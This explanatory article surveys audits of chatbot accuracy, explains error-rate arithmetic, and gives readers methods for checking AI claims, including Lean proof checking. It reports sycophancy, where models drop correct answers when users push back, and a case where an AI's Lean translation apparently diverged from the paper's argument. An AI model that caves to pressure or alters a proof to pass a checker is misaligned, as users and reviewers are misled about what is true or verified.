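A false answer misleads anyone who acts on it, whether the chatbot was lying or mistaken, so most users want to know how often chatbots give false answers. Fact-checkers, broadcasters, election groups and companies have tested this by putting everyday questions to the chatbots that the public uses, because laboratory benchmarks often use questions chosen to be difficult for models. The failure rates they published in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 90%, largely because they counted different things.

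### The same questions every day

The five chatbots in Full Fact's ten-week test were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Some of the 22 daily questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity scored the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
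- **Transparency:** the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and distinguishes fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, or the chatbot warns that it may not be.
- **Consistency:** the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers to democratically important questions are balanced, help people take part and don't amplify misinformation.

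In October 2026, Full Fact described the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Some answers gave outdated figures, left out caveats or cited sources unevenly, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some answers changed from day to day. TRT Haber reports that several chatbots, when asked when England last won a major football tournament, said 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A model update would normally change an answer only once, so if the answers switched back and forth, the more likely cause is chance or a web search that ran only on some days.

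Most of the chatbots gave the right number of small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026. Gemini calculated the number by subtraction instead of quoting the official figure, and its answer of 12,210 was wrong. A chatbot that does its own calculation can make an error that appears in none of its sources.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day helps to catch intermittent errors. If it gets the question wrong on one day in ten, at random, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error, while one who asks on 70 days will almost certainly see it. But repeating a question doesn't add to the subjects tested. Five chatbots answering 22 questions every day for ten weeks could produce 7,700 answers, and the overall error rate would still depend mainly on which 22 questions Full Fact had picked.

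Full Fact wants AI companies to submit to independent audits, and it is offering one. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full so others can check its judgements. OpenAI replied that improving factual accuracy is a main focus and that its newer models make fewer errors.

### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study of news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Broadcasters know news well, but they also compete with chatbots for their audience.

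Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports that 45% of the AI answers about news had at least one significant issue with accuracy, sources, context or the separation of opinion from fact. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and 12% of the direct quotations were inaccurate. EBU (2025) reports that 20% of the answers had major accuracy issues, so more than half of the answers with a significant issue had no major accuracy issue.

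Gemini raised the average considerably because 76% of its answers had significant issues, mostly poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

### Elections

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two auditors found very different error rates. In May, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published an audit of four chatbots (*Introducing NewsBench*). Over several months, it had evaluated their answers to 3,136 questions on politics, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rates were 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. On election questions, the overall rate was nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

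Shortly before the vote, Forum AI reported errors in almost 40% of election answers from eight models. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* gives two examples. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Claude called Representative Don Davis of North Carolina a former school superintendent, confusing him with someone else. As Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out, AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers, so the 40% is harder to assess than the figures from May.

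AI judges marked the answers in the audit published in May. Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a group of experts 86% of the time, so some of the errors they flagged may be false alarms. But if they had wrongly flagged 14% of correct answers, ChatGPT's error rate would almost certainly have been higher than the 9% the audit found. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors attributed to Claude and Grok, unless the judges treated those chatbots' answers differently.

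A much bigger audit found far fewer errors. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that researches democracy, commissioned it from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The audit covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 election races (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In the October data, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated.

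Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, about 13% of the answers from those two contained a clear error, compared with under 2% for the other five. Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected some of its data through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that its internal study comparing the interface with the ordinary website had found similar results.

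Chatbots did better on famous falsehoods. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns on voting rights, found that leading chatbots rejected widespread theories about vote-rigging, including claims about manipulated voting machines, even when users repeatedly insisted on them (UA.News, *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*). The Center published a brief on AI and election disinformation in August, and Hendrix (2026) interviews one of the brief's authors in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

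This result is compatible with the high error rates elsewhere, because many articles refute the vote-rigging theories, while a state's deadline changes and is easy to confuse with another date. But chatbots can still become less accurate on a well-known subject when a user keeps arguing. When researchers from University College London and UNESCO argued with 15 models about common climate myths, accuracy fell by 30–35%, according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026).

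### Money

In July 2026, Saturn, a British firm that builds AI tools for financial advisers, commissioned an experienced paraplanner, who prepares research for advisers, to test 18 models on 121 questions. Saturn stands to gain from evidence that ordinary chatbots give poor advice. The paraplanner asked each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. The standard was strict. An answer failed if it left out any rule, warning, figure or deadline that a qualified adviser would think essential, according to the business newspaper Mint.

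*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on financial questions. They passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions but only 12% on hard ones, which involved several tax rules at once. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall.

An answer could fail without containing a falsehood. In 37.1% of the failures, the answer was incomplete in a way that fitted no other category, and in another 18.4% it lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%. If these shares apply to the overall failure rate of 57%, then out of every 100 answers, about 32 failed because something was missing, about 5 because of an invented or outdated rule, and about 20 for other reasons.

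Missing information can still do harm. One model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest rates first, but did not mention that in Britain unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences than a credit card balance. But when any omission counts as a failure, small gaps lead to a high failure rate. If an answer needs ten items to pass, and a model includes each with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, about 43% of its answers will pass (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43).

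The consumer organisation Which? tested AI systems on money questions. ChatGPT and Perplexity had the lowest accuracy score, 58%, and Gemini had the highest, 67%. These scores cannot be compared with Saturn's because Which? used a different scoring method and tested different models.

### What counts as a failure

Several auditors judged the same answers under both a narrow and a broad definition of failure, which shows how much the definition affects the results. The table includes an earlier test of ChatGPT on financial questions, reported by the personal finance site Money.

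| Audit | Narrow definition | Rate | Broad definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Major accuracy issue | 20% | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions, May | Factual error | 36% | Factual error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |
| IFPG, October | Clear factual error | 5.1% | Clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Money | Wrong | 6% | Wrong, incomplete or misleading | 35% |
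| Saturn | Invented or outdated rule | About 5% | Anything essential missing or wrong | 57% |

AI answers can also cite sources that don't support them, which doesn't necessarily make the answers false. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites a test of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026. Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of answers cited sources that did not support them.

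Error rates also vary for reasons other than the definition used. Even on narrow definitions, the rate Forum AI published in May for election answers was seven times IFPG's rate for October. The two tested different products with different questions, and presumably had different thresholds for calling something an error. Forum AI, for example, counted quotations that a chatbot attributed to the wrong politician.

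### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Most of these audits count answers that contain at least one error, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. If a share *p* of claims is false and an answer has *n* independent claims, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When 2% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% chance of containing an error. The same system can therefore be 98% accurate when measured by claim and 67% accurate when measured by answer.

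| Share of claims that are false | 5 claims per answer | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Errors aren't independent, because one outdated page can produce several false claims in the same answer. If each answer makes 20 claims and 2% of all claims are false, there are 0.4 false claims per answer on average. The share of answers containing an error could then range from 2%, if every claim in a bad answer is false, to 40%, if no answer has more than one false claim.

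Answer length can also distort comparisons between chatbots. If ChatGPT and Grok had both gotten 1.8% of their claims wrong in Forum AI's May audit, ChatGPT's 9% error rate would correspond to answers with about 5 claims, and Grok's 43% to answers with about 31. The real difference in length was probably smaller, so ChatGPT presumably made fewer errors per claim too, but the published rates can't show how many fewer.

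Which of the two counts is more useful depends on the reader. Someone who copies a whole answer into a report needs to know how often answers contain an error. A voter who only wants the deadline needs the error rate for deadlines, because a false claim about a candidate's career in the same answer won't make her miss the deadline.

### Which questions, and which chatbot

Measuring how often AI systems are wrong in ordinary use would require a random sample of the questions people ask. The companies have those conversations, but outside auditors generally don't, so they choose questions in other ways. Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* used 15 of the most searched-for personal finance questions. Full Fact had earlier tested chatbots on false claims and recorded dozens of major errors. Such claims are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are much harder than a typical question,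 so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of how often users receive a wrong answer.

Failure rates also depend on the version of the chatbot. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The overall rate of 57% is consistent with a simple average over about ten free and seven paid models. Weighting by the number of users would probably bring it closer to 63%, since most people don't pay. Models of the same brand can perform very differently. Claude Opus 5 did best in the test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst of the free models, failing 82% of the time.

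An auditor also has to record whether the chatbot searched the web, because a model that answers from memory is at a disadvantage on deadlines and prices. But chatbots that search still make errors. Lack of web access can't be the main reason for the errors in IFPG's data, which contain 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. In Forum AI's May audit, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained a false claim.

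Companies can also change a product during a study or soon after it. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the October rate may have been out of date by the time people voted. An auditor who averages results from before and after such a change gets a rate that doesn't accurately describe either version.

### The missing human baseline

It is hard to say what a failure rate of 43% or 57% should be compared with. Saturn's standard is based on what a qualified adviser would consider essential, but an adviser who had to answer the same question at once, in a few paragraphs, might also leave some of it out. Many people who ask a chatbot about their pension would otherwise search the web, ask a relative or do nothing, and these audits don't measure how often those alternatives lead to a wrong answer.

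*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet themselves. This is some evidence that chatbots do no worse than internet search on political issues. But a study of average learning can miss a rare, serious error, such as a wrong deadline for a postal vote.

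### Has accuracy improved since 2024?

In one of the earliest tests, reported by PBS in February 2024, Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers to election questions wrong. The much lower error rates in IFPG's audit suggest progress, but that audit used different questions, products and standards. Comparisons are more informative when the same auditor repeats a test.

The States United Democracy Center, a non-profit, did this with ChatGPT and Google's AI. In 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers about elections and 6.9% of Google's contained verifiable factual errors, according to the news site CyberScoop. Both rates fell to zero in a follow-up in early 2026, but it covered only three of the original six states, and even zero errors in 200 answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%. States United also reports that the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election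 website less than half the time. By October, closer to the election, IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in ten of ChatGPT's answers about how to vote.

The EBU also reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study in 2025, but warns that the results from all 22 broadcasters can't be compared directly with the BBC's first ones. Together, these repeated tests are reasonable evidence that some widely used chatbots now make fewer plain errors on routine questions. They don't show how fast chatbots are improving, and the conclusion can't be extended to medicine or money, where the audits described here used different questions and standards.

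The trend is less favourable for false stories in the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat such stories. The average rate at which they did so rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later (NewsGuard, 2025), and was above 28% in January 2026 (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The stories change between tests, so some of the change may reflect how hard they were. Some of the rise may also come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined to answer questions about the British election of July 2024, and a chatbot that declines can't repeat a false story. If a chatbot starts answering ten questions it used to decline and gets three wrong, its error rate on them rises from zero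 to 30%, but users also get seven correct answers they would not have received before.

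## How can a reader check a claim?

A chatbot's error rate doesn't show which of its statements are wrong, so a reader who intends to act on a statement has to check it. The procedure below has five steps. Most of the evidence for them is indirect and comes from studies of the errors each step would catch.

1. **Pick out the claims on which a decision depends.** Many of the claims in a chatbot's answer don't directly answer the question, so a reader can often skip them. Local details deserve priority. The blogger humbleknowledge, in *Large Language Epistemology*, argues that models are more dependable on facts that hold everywhere than on anything that needs local context. The post offers no test of this, but it fits the errors that auditors found in voting rules, which differ between American states.
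2. **Decide what would settle each claim.** An official rule settles a deadline, and nothing yet settles a prediction. Where people look affects the verdict. When Amatya and colleagues checked long biographies against Wikipedia instead of the wider web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points.
3. **Go to the original source.** This is the law, dataset, study or recording from which everyone else took the claim. Only the original words can expose an inaccurate quotation, such as those the EBU found in AI answers about news.
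4. **Check the date and scope.** The source has to cover the right period, place and group of people. Full Fact points out that outdated answers have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements.
5. **Look for independent confirmation.** A second source adds most when it reached the claim in a different way. Two newspapers that quote the same press release count as one source.

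### Lateral reading

In *Lateral Reading*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2017) watched 45 people decide whether to trust unfamiliar live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates.

In one task, historians and fact-checkers compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Many of the historians judged the sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and a number of them concluded that the College was more reputable, according to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*. The fact-checkers did not make this mistake. One explanation is that historians are used to scholarly publishing, where editors and reviewers check citations, whereas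 anyone can add footnotes to a website.

Historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on the page and studying it closely. Fact-checkers read laterally, skimming the page and then opening new tabs to see what other sites said about the organisation behind it. They also chose carefully which links to open, which the researchers call click restraint. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* reports that the fact-checkers quickly found credible information in another task, which was to find out who had financed a California lawsuit.

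Readers who open new tabs to check a claim also need some skill at searching. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students who read laterally forgot to put quotation marks around an exact phrase. The comparison between fact-checkers and these groups can't show how much of the fact-checkers' success came from lateral reading, because the groups were small and fact-checkers differ from historians in other ways too. Teaching studies are better evidence that the method itself helps. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone et al., 2021), which tested an online college course, cites several studies in which school and college students became better at evaluating online material after lessons in fact-checkers' strategies.

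A chatbot's answer usually has no author to look up, so lateral reading applies mainly to the pages it cites. When a reader searches for information about those pages, the results may start with an AI summary, which she should scroll past because it needs checking too.

### One answer, step by step

Gemini, for example, wrongly gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. Suppose a voter received this answer in mid-October, along with the claims that she needed no reason to vote by post and that postal voting had grown sharply in 2020.

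She is deciding whether to apply now or wait. The claim about the growth of postal voting doesn't affect that choice, so she skips it and starts with the deadline. State law sets the date, so she can check it on the state's election website or with her county election office.

She finds on the state's website that the county must receive her application by 5 p.m. on 27 October and her completed ballot by 8 p.m. on 3 November. Gemini had given 3 November as the application deadline. If she had searched only for "Pennsylvania", "postal ballot" and "3 November", she would have found many accurate pages containing all three and might have taken them as support for Gemini's answer.

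Next she checks that the page is about the November election, because a page left over from the May primary would give the deadline as 12 May. She also checks what the deadline means and who it applies to. The application has to arrive by that date, not just be posted by then, and different rules cover military voters and people with emergencies.

She could phone the county election office to confirm the deadline. A newspaper that copied the date from the state's website would add little. The state sets the deadline, so a second source can only show whether she misread the state's page or the page is out of date. She rejects the chatbot's claim and applies that day.

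### Asking "are you sure?"

A reader can quickly ask a chatbot whether it is sure, but the reply is hard to interpret. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged models with that question and with variants in which the user claimed a teacher's support or a doctorate in linguistics. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) report that models changed 46% of their answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks.

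Later studies count separately how often a model abandons a right answer when challenged and how often it corrects a wrong one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they answered multiple-choice questions. One model, Qwen3-4B, answered 66% of general knowledge questions correctly before the challenge. When allowed a long reply, it then corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which is about 15 corrections and 9 new errors per 100 questions. When Lee limited its replies to about 70 words, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the benefit disappeared.

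If a model is right with frequency *a*, repairs a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 8 points. But the rates depend on the questions. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B started at 86% and still gained 4 points, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers.

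Other small models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without a reason led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones.

Larger commercial models differ from one another too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic questions. Under most of the civil challenges, Sonnet wrote out new calculations in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and Haiku replied without showing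 any work, it switched its answer 98% of the time.

A changed answer is therefore a reason to check the claim elsewhere, but it doesn't show which answer is right. New working that the reader can follow is better evidence than an apology. Asking the question again in a new conversation avoids the pressure of a challenge, and different answers are again a warning. A reader can also ask how confident the model is. Chatbots are often overconfident, but Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* advises treating an admission of low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

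### Asking for sources

A list of links makes an answer look checked, much as footnotes made the College's website look scholarly. The tests of citations showed that a linked page may be real and still not support the claim beside it, so a link gives readers little reason to believe a claim until they have read the page.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the system also provided sources.

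### Asking a second model

If two people who have never met give the same answer, they are probably right, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they make the same mistakes more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

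A different brand name may not mean a different model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

Taking a vote among many models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't show which model. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few questions were faulty or depended on a document the models didn't have, which may have added to the agreement.

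Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs in one test. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The value of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is roughly that of

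*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is about 1.4.

The same correlation can be used to estimate how much a second opinion adds to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and both right on 81%, so when they agreed, they would be wrong 1 time in 82, or 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%, and both are right on about 86%. The second model's agreement then lowers the chance of error from 10% to about 6.6%, while a reader who assumed independent errors would expect 1.2%.

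Agreement between AI models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately. All four never gave the same wrong answer to any of the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but they gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time on graduate science questions and 14% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. On most of the tests, choosing the answer that different models agreed on also worked better than taking one model's most common answer.

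Two models that independently give the same obscure birthday are more likely to be right than two that agree on a yes-or-no question, because wrong birthdays are less likely to match by chance. Their agreement is weak evidence if both learned the same myth or found the same web page. Disagreement is useful either way, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

### What an imperfect checker tells you

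A second model, a fact-checking app and a hurried colleague are all imperfect checkers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 80 false claims and 90 true ones, so 80 of the 170 flagged claims are false (47%), as are 20 of the 830 unflagged claims (2.4%).

A flag from this checker is therefore slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real error, even though the checker catches four errors in five. That likelihood depends heavily on what share of the claims were false to begin with.

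| Claims that are false | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

The checker's success rate can also be lower on the false claims. If a second chatbot shares many of the first one's mistakes and flags only 40 of the 100 false claims, 6.9% of the unflagged claims are false, not much below the original 10%.

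### How people judge AI answers

Readers often don't check an answer because it already seems right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

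Hedged wording can also improve people's decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Hedging helps only if the system does it more often when it is wrong.

Experiments on AI fact checks have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people who read a model's explanations judged claims faster than people who used search results, and about as accurately. But they relied too much on wrong explanations. Asking the model to argue both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but worked no better than search.

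DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT on political headlines, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. It labelled 90% of the false headlines as false. Yet its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by humans did. Readers who saw ChatGPT's verdicts believed true headlines less when it wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was unsure.

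A convincing explanation can make a wrong verdict more harmful. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about headlines more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong label without an explanation. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, so reading the argument critically gives some protection. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and readers can catch that only by checking the premise. Newer models would probably give fewer wrong verdicts, but the experiments give little reason to expect people to notice the rest.

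### When checking costs more than it saves

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *d* the chance that a check would expose the error, and *L* the cost of acting on it. Ignoring the harm from wrongly rejecting a true claim, a check is worth its cost when that cost is less than

*p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose that 10% of claims of some kind are false and that a five-minute check exposes 80% of the errors. Checking then saves time on average only if acting on an error would waste more than about an hour. That threshold falls to about 13 minutes if the imperfect checker has flagged the claim, and rises to more than four hours if the checker has passed it. A release date mentioned in a conversation about films isn't worth checking, because an error would do almost no harm. Almost any claim about a voting deadline or a dose of medicine is worth a five-minute check, because a missed deadline or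 a wrong dose can't be undone.

A reader who would take an umbrella whether the chance of rain was 60% or 80% doesn't need to check which figure is right, because the answer wouldn't change what she does. Checking can also use up all the time that the chatbot saved. At five minutes each, checking 20 important claims in a report would take 100 minutes, and the reader might do better to start from the sources and write the report herself. The Pennsylvania voter needed only one date, and could have found it sooner by opening the state's website first.

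## How can claims beyond the reader's expertise be tested?

The Pennsylvania voter could settle her question because she could understand the state's website. Almost nobody can do the same for a new theorem in algebraic geometry, and AI systems now produce such theorems by the hundred. Computers can check formal proofs of some of these theorems. For other claims, people can ask experts to review the work, have two models argue opposite sides, or ask the system for predictions and see whether they come true.

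### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a proof that a model finds after a thousand failed attempts is still valid if the kernel accepts it.

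The kernel doesn't check whether the proof relies on extra assumptions that nobody has justified. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry". Both problems are fairly easy to deal with because software can list the assumptions and gaps.

Making sure that the formal statement means the same as the informal one is harder. Lean's conventions can differ from everyday ones. For example, its natural numbers can't be negative, so it gives 3 − 5 as 0. The familiar rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5. A formal theorem can also be true but empty if its conditions contradict each other. If a theorem is about prime numbers divisible by 4, which don't exist, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them.

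The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper with a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may change a step so that Lean accepts it, and the original step could be wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem may well be true, but Lean did not check the argument in the paper.

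Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This means no program can translate every possible text faithfully, but it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. A model it had not released produced nearly all of them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors.

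OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this sign error, because the steps after it would no longer follow.

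Mathematicians have made slow progress with the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean verification. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Outsiders could then see how often its attempts fail, which would help them decide how far to trust an unchecked one.

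Some researchers are already using results that nobody has confirmed. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He wasn't sure that anyone understood the proof. If it has a flaw, any work he builds on it may be flawed too, just as one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

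Lean also can't confirm a company's claims about a theorem, such as that it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

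### Checking a proof that nobody can read

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much a careful check can establish. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Its roughly 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, were too many for anyone to check by reading. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and others checked it in stages.

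1. They compiled every file. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors.
2. They listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.
3. They ran the proof through Lean's kernel and other checkers, in case the kernel had a fault. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.
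4. They compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether it implied other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal version had accidentally been too weak, it would probably have failed this test.

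A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, and it doesn't depend on trusting Claude or Anthropic. The hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its statement is short and uses familiar concepts. A translator has many more chances to make a mistake with a theorem that needs pages of new definitions.

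The check has done much less to explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. In late November, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Expert review and replication

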